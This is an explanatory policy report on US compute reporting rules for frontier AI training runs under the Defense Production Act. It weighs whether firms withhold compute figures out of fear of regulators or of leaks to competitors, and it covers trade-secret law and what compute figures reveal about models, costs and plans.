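# Confidentiality of AI Compute Reports and Firms' Fear of Leaks to Competitors

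## What AI firms have been asked to report about training runs

Compute reporting means telling a government how much computing power a firm uses, or plans to use, to build an AI model. In January 2024, the United States made it compulsory for selected companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950. It later proposed requiring regular reports, but the proposal never took effect. Firms tend to keep these figures private, and anyone who wants to revive the requirement needs to know whether they fear the government receiving the reports or competitors who might see them.

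An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, the model learns from data as a large set of chips repeatedly adjusts those numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during the run. Developers write it as a power of ten, so 10^26 operations means a one followed by 26 zeros. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Compute suits this purpose because a firm can estimate it before a run starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

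Compute reports contain data about the training run, such as its scale, its timing and the location of the chips. A firm could file a complete report without disclosing its training data, which is the text, images and other material that a model learns from.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect two sets of reports, which Commerce summarized in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" had to describe their current and planned training, the security measures around it, who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing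 cluster, meaning a set of chips wired together closely enough to work on one task, had to report its location and computing power.

The order defined dual-use models partly by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding software vulnerabilities to attack. A firm cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order also set numerical reporting thresholds, which Commerce could update. The thresholds were 10^26 operations for a training run, 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, and 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

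The two main numbers are roughly matched. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training falls well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, and at a third of that speed the same run would take about five weeks.

Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that collected the reports, already used section 705 of the law to survey industries that matter to the military, mostly in one-off surveys. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, gives the history in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) and notes that one survey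 covered artificial intelligence as early as 1994.

BIS issued its mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In public, the White House presented the survey as being about safety more than scale. Ben Buchanan, its special adviser on AI, said in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release. Eight months later, BIS described the survey as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

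The proposed rule of September 2024 would have made the reporting permanent, and it would have changed who had to speak first. Under the existing regulations nobody has to answer until BIS sends a survey, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explained in Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024). Under the proposal a firm would have had to come forward unprompted, in these steps:

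1. Every quarter, the firm would e-mail BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15.
2. BIS would reply with questions, and the firm would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the firm would have 14 days to correct it. Follow-up questions would carry a deadline of seven days.
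4. A firm with nothing further to report would still have to confirm that fact for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop writing.

The questions had to cover the subjects in the executive order, but BIS reserved the right to ask about others. The order did not list the exact amount of training compute, so BIS would have learned from the first e-mail only that a run exceeded 10^26 operations, and would have had to ask for the figure. For clusters, the order did call for the total computing power.

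BIS also specified that a multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, counted as two operations, so a firm that treated it as one would have halved its reported compute. BIS measured clusters by their theoretical maximum speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds chips can reach by skipping multiplications by zero.

In September 2024 BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use. Firms would therefore mostly have reported plans at first, which are awkward to disclose because a competitor who learns of them still has time to react. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", asked the public how it should collect and store the data, and committed to treating every submission as confidential under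 section 705(d) of the DPA.

Some critics thought the whole scheme misused the law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the DPA is an emergency statute and should not be used for other purposes in normal times. Bullock considered this a fair policy objection but a weak legal one, because Congress has defined "national defense" very broadly. He also thought a lawsuit unlikely, since none of the leading developers that commented had opposed mandatory reporting in principle. He predicted that BIS would soon adopt an amended version of the rule unless the next administration scrapped it.

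### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, and BIS did not finalize the rule. The rule would have added section 702.7 to Title 15 of the federal regulations, but Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 on July 20, 2026, according to the government's online edition, eCFR's *National Security Industrial Base Regulations*. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, also lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, although its copy of the text dates from November 2024.

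Whether Commerce ever formally withdrew the proposal is less certain. The rule's number does not appear among the Commerce entries in the federal *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists the actions agencies completed in fiscal 2025. This is weak evidence, because an agency can let a proposal lapse without completing any action on it. Either way, firms have no duty to file under the proposal, because a proposed rule does not create one.

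BIS kept its power to conduct the survey after the order ended. The general survey regulations remain in the Code of Federal Regulations, and in 2025 BIS sought to extend the paperwork clearance for its industry surveys (*National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*), the same clearance it had intended to use for the AI reports. As long as Congress keeps renewing the DPA, BIS could send AI developers another survey, and they would have to answer it.

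No standing federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced the rule by December 1, 2026. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on September 29, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as a voluntary set of internal controls and audits with no formal enforcement mechanism, and mentions no reporting of compute. Jay Clayton, the head of the federal task force on AI, has spoken of mandatory reporting of incidents rather than compute, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). In Congress, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, one of the main candidates for creating a federal duty, was still under revision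 as of December 1, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). State and European laws impose their own duties.

### Four ways to hide compute

The phrase "hiding compute" can refer to four quite different kinds of conduct, and only one of them is plainly unlawful.

The 2024 survey and the proposed rule called for reports to BIS but not for publication, so a firm could have complied in full without publishing any figures. Not publishing a figure is therefore poor evidence that a firm is hiding anything from a regulator.

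A firm can also lawfully avoid reporting by keeping a run below the threshold. A run of 9 × 10^25 operations, for example, would have triggered no report under the proposed rule. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a firm had stopped there to avoid reporting, because it might instead have lacked chips or money, or found that further training would add little.

Splitting a run means dividing the training across sites or stages so that no part appears to cross a threshold. Whether this is lawful depends on how operations are counted under the rule. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and did not mention location. Training one model across two data centers is therefore one run, and the operations at both count toward the 10^26 threshold.

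For the cluster threshold, BIS counted machines as one cluster only if data center links faster than 300 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines. Suppose a firm has two sites, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, with a slower link between them. Neither site is a reportable cluster, although a single site with their combined capacity would be. A training run of more than 10^26 operations across both sites would still be reportable. The firm could therefore have avoided reporting its hardware by splitting it between sites, but it would still have had to report the run.

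It is less clear whether a firm can count the stages of training separately. Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data, and then shape its behavior with further training, called fine-tuning. BIS included both in its definition of training. Suppose that a firm uses 7 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model and 5 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The firm must report if the stages are added together, since the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither stage crosses the threshold by itself. Adding them seems the better reading because BIS specifically mentioned fine-tuning, but the proposal contains no explicit rule for summing stages or for a model that a firm keeps training for months after its release. A firm could therefore count the stages separately in good faith.

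Omitting or falsifying a report is plainly unlawful wherever a duty to report exists. The regulations reproduced in BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys* require anyone who receives a survey to answer it completely. If BIS asks for specific information and receives only aggregate information, it treats the reply as a failure to comply. A private non-disclosure agreement is no excuse, so a cloud provider could not cite its contract with an AI developer as a reason to refuse. BIS can respond to a refusal with a subpoena and then ask a court to enforce it. Willful failure to comply is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for companies of this size, so the main deterrent is presumably the risk of prison for the people responsible. AI developers currently have no DPA report to file, however, because no survey is outstanding and no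 rule is in force.

A firm might hide the scale of its training from a regulator for either of two reasons. It may fear what the regulator will do with the figure. BIS gave some reason for this fear in 2024, when it wrote that the reports would help the government decide whether "action is needed" to make models safer or more secure. Or the firm may fear that a report will reach a competitor through a leak, a theft or an official who changes jobs. BIS's assurances partly address both fears. It promises confidentiality, and it states on its survey page that individual responses will not affect an organization's eligibility for government funding, though it offers no assurance there about future regulation.

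A firm's conduct seldom shows whether it wants to avoid the regulator's attention or a leak to competitors, since holding a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations avoids both risks. The distinction matters for policy because a promise of confidentiality can do much to ease the fear of leaks to competitors. It does little for a firm that worries about the agency itself, since the agency still reads the report.

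## What a training compute figure tells a competitor

A promise of confidentiality matters to a firm only if its compute report contains something that competitors do not already know. That might be the compute of a finished training run, the compute and date of a planned run, the size and location of a cluster, or how the firm divides a run between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, such as coding problems, and learns from a score for each attempt. The 2023 executive order did not mention the division between the two stages, but BIS could have asked about it under its proposed rule.

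Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business, financial or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

Before 2016, whether information could be a trade secret depended on what "the public" knew. Congress then changed the wording to refer to people who could profit from the information, so the status of a compute figure depends on what a handful of rival developers know. A figure that every engineer at a rival lab has heard is not a trade secret, even if it was never published. Congress also provided that reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means of acquiring a trade secret. A rival that works out a cluster's size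 from satellite photographs has therefore not stolen a trade secret, and if the calculation is easy enough, the size was never one.

The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, allows facts that an employee has merely memorized to qualify as trade secrets. This helps AI developers, because a training run's compute is a single number that is easy to memorize. Most developers could also easily show that they take reasonable measures to keep these figures secret, since they withhold them from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's compute. The harder questions are whether rivals could find out the figures anyway and whether they would benefit from knowing them.

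### From compute to the size of a model

A competitor can use simple arithmetic to make a guess about a model from the compute used in its finished training run. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI, gives the standard rule on its methods page, *Estimation*, as C = 6ND. C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two needed to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

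That is one equation with two unknowns. A second equation comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models to find how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. They found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, on the same compute budget. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, D = 20N.

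Combining the two equations gives C = 120N², so N is the square root of C/120. For a reported 10^26 operations, N is about 0.9 trillion parameters and D is about 18 trillion tokens. Because the cost of running a model rises with the number of parameters it uses per token, a rival that trusted this result could estimate what the firm pays to produce each answer. That would help the rival guess how far the firm could cut its prices.

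Grok 4 offers a rough check of the formula. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations, from which the formula gives 2 trillion parameters. According to Alan D. Thompson, a commentator who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, Elon Musk, the head of Grok's developer xAI, said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were built on a 3-trillion-parameter model. The formula's result is a third too low, which is fairly close for such a simple calculation, but this may be partly luck. Thompson also reports that xAI described Grok 4 as an upgrade through post-training, the training that follows pre-training, rather than as a newly pre-trained model. If half of the compute went into post-training, the formula gives only 1.4 trillion parameters, less than half of Musk's figure.

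The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also less certain than it looks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation, which starts from a formula for the model's prediction error, E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) grow. Experiments suggest that α and β are nearly equal. If they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) for any compute budget. With α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. A change of 10% in B/A moves the best ratio by about 30%, so a developer with different data or a different model design could easily have a different optimum.

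Developers also depart on purpose from the optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while developers now train some models far beyond 20 because a small model with a lot of training is cheap to run.

Reinforcement learning has weakened the inference more. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training, so the total was almost the same as the pre-training figure. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, and developers quickly expanded post-training. A total of 10^26 operations may now be almost any mixture of the two. The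 model also generates much of its own text during reinforcement learning, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, so C = 6ND does not describe that stage well.

The table gives the size that a competitor would infer from the same report of 10^26 operations under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the run | Parameters | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All pre-training, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
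| All pre-training, 2 tokens per parameter | 2.9 trillion | 6 trillion |
| All pre-training, 200 tokens per parameter | 0.3 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Half reinforcement learning, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Nine-tenths reinforcement learning, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.3 trillion | 6 trillion |

Mixture-of-experts designs widen the range further. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI counts only those active parameters when it applies the formula. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, the 0.9 trillion in the first row would be its active parameters, and it would have about 9 trillion in total. It is also unclear whether the 20-to-1 rule should apply to active or total parameters, since Hoffmann and colleagues derived it from models that use every parameter for every token.

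In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, so the small model's own compute can be modest even though the larger model took much more to train. Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include the larger model's compute. Two firms using identical methods could therefore report very different figures in good faith.

### What compute adds to public benchmark scores

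A competitor learns more from a training compute figure by comparing it with the model's results on public tests. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra a combined capability score of 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The scores alone don't show whether OpenAI's lead came from better methods or more compute. If Anthropic learned that OpenAI had trained Astra with a third of the compute used for Fable 5.1, it would infer that OpenAI had better algorithmic efficiency, meaning more capability for each operation, and would know that there were better methods to look for. If Astra had instead taken ten times as much compute as Fable 5.1, Anthropic could conclude that OpenAI had gained its lead by using more compute.

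Rivals cannot always learn how efficiently a firm trains its models from outside estimates of its compute. When Epoch AI lacks better evidence, it estimates a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is public. This method assumes that the closed model is about as efficient as the others, so it cannot show that a firm is unusually efficient. For leading 2024 models, Epoch AI used only comparison models with efficiency similar to or better than that of Meta's Llama 3 family. It advises leaving such estimates out of studies of benchmarks and compute. A leaked report would give a rival the actual compute figure, which this method cannot provide.

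OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded a month later that it had probably taken less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks. A rival that had seen both totals in June would have had early evidence that OpenAI was favoring post-training over size. A compute figure can also suggest that a firm gained little from training a larger model. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some observers suspect that it lacked other labs' algorithmic improvements. xAI might well prefer that its rivals not know exactly how much compute Grok 4 took.

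A competitor can also use a compute figure to estimate what a firm spent on training, though not very precisely. Epoch AI's estimates of training costs assume that chips rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and that pre-training runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed. On Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 10^26 operations of pre-training would then cost roughly $60 million to $280 million. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% of theoretical speed, so the same number of operations would cost $105 million to $840 million. Training in 16-bit arithmetic, at which the chip runs half as fast, would double both ranges. To estimate the cost with any confidence, a competitor needs to know how the firm divided the run between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

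A competitor that knows a training run's compute and cluster size can estimate how long the run will take. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s would take between six and fourteen weeks at those pre-training speeds. If the competitor also knew the starting date, it could add time for testing and estimate the release date.

### Why a plan is worth more than a past total

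A release date is useful to a rival mainly before the release, and the six months' notice in the proposed BIS rule would have left a rival time to bring forward its own launch, rent more chips, or hold a model back until it was stronger.

Pressure from rivals can affect whether a developer releases a model quickly or trains a larger one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model partly because Anthropic's models were outperforming its own at coding, and a larger one would have taken too long. A developer facing that choice would want to know whether a rival's large training run will finish in spring or autumn.

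A firm's plan for a training run also gives rivals evidence about experiments they cannot see. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that developers need to run experiments before committing to a long and costly pre-training run, to be sure they have the right algorithms. A firm that schedules a run ten times larger than its last one has probably seen good results at small scale, which is useful for a rival to know even if it cannot guess what those results were.

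A past total, by contrast, becomes less useful to a competitor over time. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so on that trend a record run is about a fifth the size of the record a year later. What a rival learns about efficiency may stay useful longer, but once a model is on the market, rivals can test it and see how its developer prices it.

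A firm's plans are of limited use to a rival because the firm may change them. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) describes how Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A rival that had rushed its own launch to beat that model would have done so unnecessarily.

Competitors would also learn little from a bare notice that one of the biggest developers plans to exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI projected that between about 10 and 80 notable models would exceed that level by 2027. For OpenAI or Google, the sensitive information would be the exact compute and dates in their answers to BIS's follow-up questions. The first e-mail to BIS would reveal more about a smaller company that nobody suspected of planning such a run.

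### What firms advertise and outsiders can see

Clusters are much less secret than training runs, partly because firms boast about them. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet at three successive year-ends (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts). It is the only leading lab to have done so, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on social media that OpenAI would bring "well over 1 million GPUs" online by the end of the year. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced an agreement for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity starting in 2027.

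These firms cite their rivals' computing capacity to impress investors. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. The memo leaked, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses it as the main basis for its own estimate of Anthropic's fleet. At least one competitor had therefore already estimated a rival's total computing power without a government report.

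Large data centers are also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits, and publishes their locations, power capacity and construction timelines. In November 2026 it put the largest known site at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and estimated that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Watching the construction therefore gives a competitor far more warning than a six-month notice to BIS would.

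The estimates of whole fleets at the end of 2025 are reasonably tight, measured in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate by Epoch AI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
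| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

For OpenAI, Epoch AI converted the disclosed power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix in each year. It then checked the result against reports of OpenAI's cloud spending, which gave 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. Anthropic's figure is less certain because, as Epoch AI notes, OpenAI's memo may be biased, and the reported cloud spending points to a smaller fleet. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, although the memo put its power at about 75% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or late growth in capacity could explain the gap.

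Financial documents can also reveal details of a firm's compute. When Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026, it disclosed a compute and infrastructure bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, along with contracts naming suppliers, amounts and dates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers accounted for at most 27% of that bill. Anthropic did not state its capacity in gigawatts or its mix of chips, and did not separate spending on training from spending on research.

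Anthropic also left the total of its future computing commitments blank in its IPO filing, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Reuters had already reported at least $518 billion from an earlier, confidential version. The blank is weak evidence of what Anthropic considers sensitive, because companies usually fill in such figures before they sell the shares.

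Knowing the size of a firm's fleet does not give a competitor the compute of a particular training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and that in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A fleet equal to 1.7 million H100s, working for 90 days at a quarter of its theoretical speed, would perform about 6.5 × 10^27 operations. A single training run could have used about 3 × 10^26 operations if it took 5% of that total, or about 3 × 10^27 if it took 50%, which is a tenfold range.

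Direct estimates of a training run's compute can span an even wider range. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's published design and data. When it can't, it multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed efficiency. For example, OpenAI stated that one version of its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations per second and 30% efficiency, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

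Developers of closed models rarely publish even that much now. The institute gives each estimate a 90% interval, which is a factor of 3 either way for estimates it rates confident, 10 for likely, and 31 for speculative. It still rates its GPT-4 estimate speculative because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, so the interval spans a nearly thousandfold range.

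The estimates for Anthropic's models show how limited the evidence can be. Epoch AI estimated 1.6 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3 Opus from benchmark scores, and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. It labels both figures low-precision.

Outsiders have even less evidence about the training compute of closed models from 2026. On September 22, 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 operations by then. It seems more likely that outsiders lack the evidence to estimate the newer runs than that developers slowed down, because Epoch AI had expected growth to resume. In November, Epoch AI could still estimate Anthropic's compute spending for the third quarter at nearly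 $10 billion, but none of the recent work listed in its *Publications* at the end of that month was about the compute of an individual 2026 model.

### Which items are still secret

The size and location of a large cluster would mostly fail the statutory test. Firms advertise their clusters, and a rival can lawfully find most of what they don't advertise from photographs, permits and financial filings. But a developer that rents chips from several cloud providers may have capacity that rivals can't attribute to it from photographs, and an agreement to rent a site could stay secret until the supplier announces it.

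The exact compute used in a finished training run probably qualifies as a trade secret for recent closed models. Rivals can estimate it, but their estimates may be off by a factor of ten, so the true figure is not "readily ascertainable". The figure has modest value to rivals, mostly because they can compare it with the model's scores to judge efficiency, and that value fades over time. They could also use the Chinchilla rule to estimate the model's parameter count from it, but that estimate is too unreliable to be worth much.

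Firms have a stronger case for keeping the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning compute confidential. Competitors can't see the split in satellite images or benchmark scores, and they need it to interpret the total. It also bears on how every developer allocates its next block of compute.

The compute and date of a planned run have the strongest claim to confidentiality, if the report gives actual figures and not just notice that the run will cross the threshold. Outsiders have no way to work these out, and a rival that learns them still has time to act.

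## Whether firms hide compute from fear of regulation or fear of competitors

Filing a compute report can hurt a firm in three ways. The firm must spend staff time and fees on preparing and filing the report. The report may make later rules, inspections or restrictions more likely. And if a competitor learns what the firm reported, the firm could lose money or its lead. A promise of confidentiality mainly reduces this last risk.

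### What the paperwork would cost

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that its proposed survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. It expected to cover at most 15 companies. Split among 15, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's time. BIS did not estimate the cost of those hours, but at an assumed average of $200 an hour for engineers, managers and lawyers, each firm would spend about $67,000 a year.

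On Epoch AI's assumptions, the smallest reportable training run, at 10^26 operations, costs roughly $60 million to $280 million in pre-training, so the paperwork would add between 0.02% and 0.1%. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second needs about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting them at $1.50 an hour each would cost about $76,000 an hour, more than a year of reports.

Industry groups thought BIS had underestimated how long reporting would take. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, told BIS that its members found this kind of reporting "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, wrote that BIS "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said reporting would take time because a firm would have to coordinate the staff who run its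 computing infrastructure, the teams that build and test its models, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for compute, and the lawyers who support all of them.

None of the three groups offered its own estimate. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also described 333 hours as the most any respondent would need, when it was the least. BIS fixed the total at 5,000 hours, so if only five companies had crossed the thresholds, each would have needed 1,000.

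BIS may have underestimated the paperwork, but its estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to influence a firm's decision. If the reports took ten times as long as BIS estimated and every hour cost $1,000, the rate of an expensive outside lawyer, the firm would spend $3.3 million a year. That is about 1% to 6% of the cost of the smallest reportable run, and a firm would be unlikely to redesign a training run to save that much.

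The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) agrees with BIS that compliance costs are minimal relative to the cost of developing large models or running computing clusters. The advocacy group supported the rule, so it had a reason to call the costs small. Its position is compatible with that of SIIA, which disputed the number of hours compliance would take but did not compare them with the cost of developing a model.

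Hours may sometimes be a poor measure of the burden. Answering follow-up questions within seven days could take up a researcher's time in the middle of a training run, when the firm can least spare it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that open-source projects with many informal contributors may be unable to say who owns or possesses a model's weights. But few informal projects could afford a run above 10^26 operations, and BIS expected only "well-resourced" technology companies to cross the thresholds.

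The paperwork also barely grows with the size of the run. A firm answers much the same questions about a run of 2 × 10^26 operations as about one ten times larger, so avoiding paperwork is no reason to hide how far a run went past the threshold.

### Secrecy before any US duty to report

OpenAI stopped publishing training compute before the US government asked for it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released in March 2023, contains no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". President Biden signed the executive order on compute reporting seven months later.

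OpenAI did include a graph in that report that plots prediction error against training compute for GPT-4 and smaller models, some trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. However, OpenAI scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. Readers can see how quickly the error fell as compute grew, but they cannot tell how many operations any of the models took. An absolute figure for one model would have let a rival planning its own training runs calculate the rest.

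OpenAI could not have been evading a reporting duty, because none existed at the time. It may still have feared regulation, if it expected a very large published figure to attract attention from lawmakers. It also listed compute alongside four other items, and its reasons may not apply equally to all of them. With dataset construction, for example, a developer might worry about copyright claims.

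The safety reason does not fit neatly into any of the three categories. OpenAI apparently thought that technical details could be harmful if the wrong people had them. That is an argument against publishing the details, but not against reporting them to a government in confidence. The same is true of the competitive reason, provided that the government keeps the report secret.

Other developers have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Nine of the indicators concern compute, such as the operations used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware, the duration of the run, and how the developer divides compute among its teams. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies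 disclosed least about.

Before the drop, the average score had risen from 37 in the index's first edition, in October 2023, to 58 in the second, in May 2024. In the first edition, every company was opaque about its compute use. For the second, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on public information, and several revealed for the first time how many operations and what hardware they had used.

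The 18-point fall somewhat overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. A low score can also mean that a company put little effort into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI among the six companies whose reports the researchers had to write themselves.

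Cases in which a company stopped disclosing information are more telling. AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, stated in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its flagship model, and also gave its energy use and carbon emissions. Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed none of these figures in 2025. That training run used less than a hundredth of the compute that would have triggered a report to BIS, so the US rule can hardly explain the change. The company may have feared competitors, or it may simply not have calculated the figures for its newer model.

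Larger companies also published less about their models. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5.

Fear of US regulation explains the timing of disclosures poorly. Companies disclosed more in May 2024, four months after BIS sent out its compulsory survey, and less in 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order behind the survey. Firms that hid compute mainly from US regulators should have done the opposite. However, the companies that disclosed the most new information in 2024 included small ones that were probably far below the BIS threshold. The European Union and California had also adopted AI laws by the end of 2025, so developers faced less federal regulation but more regulation elsewhere.

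Developers also withhold information that no US regulator had specifically asked for. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Help Net Security's summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that most notable models released in 2025 came without their training code. Neither the executive order nor the proposed rule listed training code among the subjects of a report. The obvious reason to withhold the code is to protect it from competitors, and developers may withhold compute figures for the same reason.

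### What a report could lead to

The cost of future regulation is harder to estimate than the cost of paperwork, because the rules do not exist yet. In October 2024, the law firm Dorsey (2024) advised that the proposed rule would not itself restrict anything, but that the information BIS collected could lead to further regulation of cross-border AI activities.

BIS also described uses for the reports beyond safety, writing in the Federal Register that the government must be ready to ensure that US companies' models are "available to the defense industrial base". A developer might read that as a hint that the government could one day use the DPA to make it supply its models. But BIS also wanted to know whether it should stimulate the development of certain models, so a report could conceivably have brought a firm support instead of restrictions.

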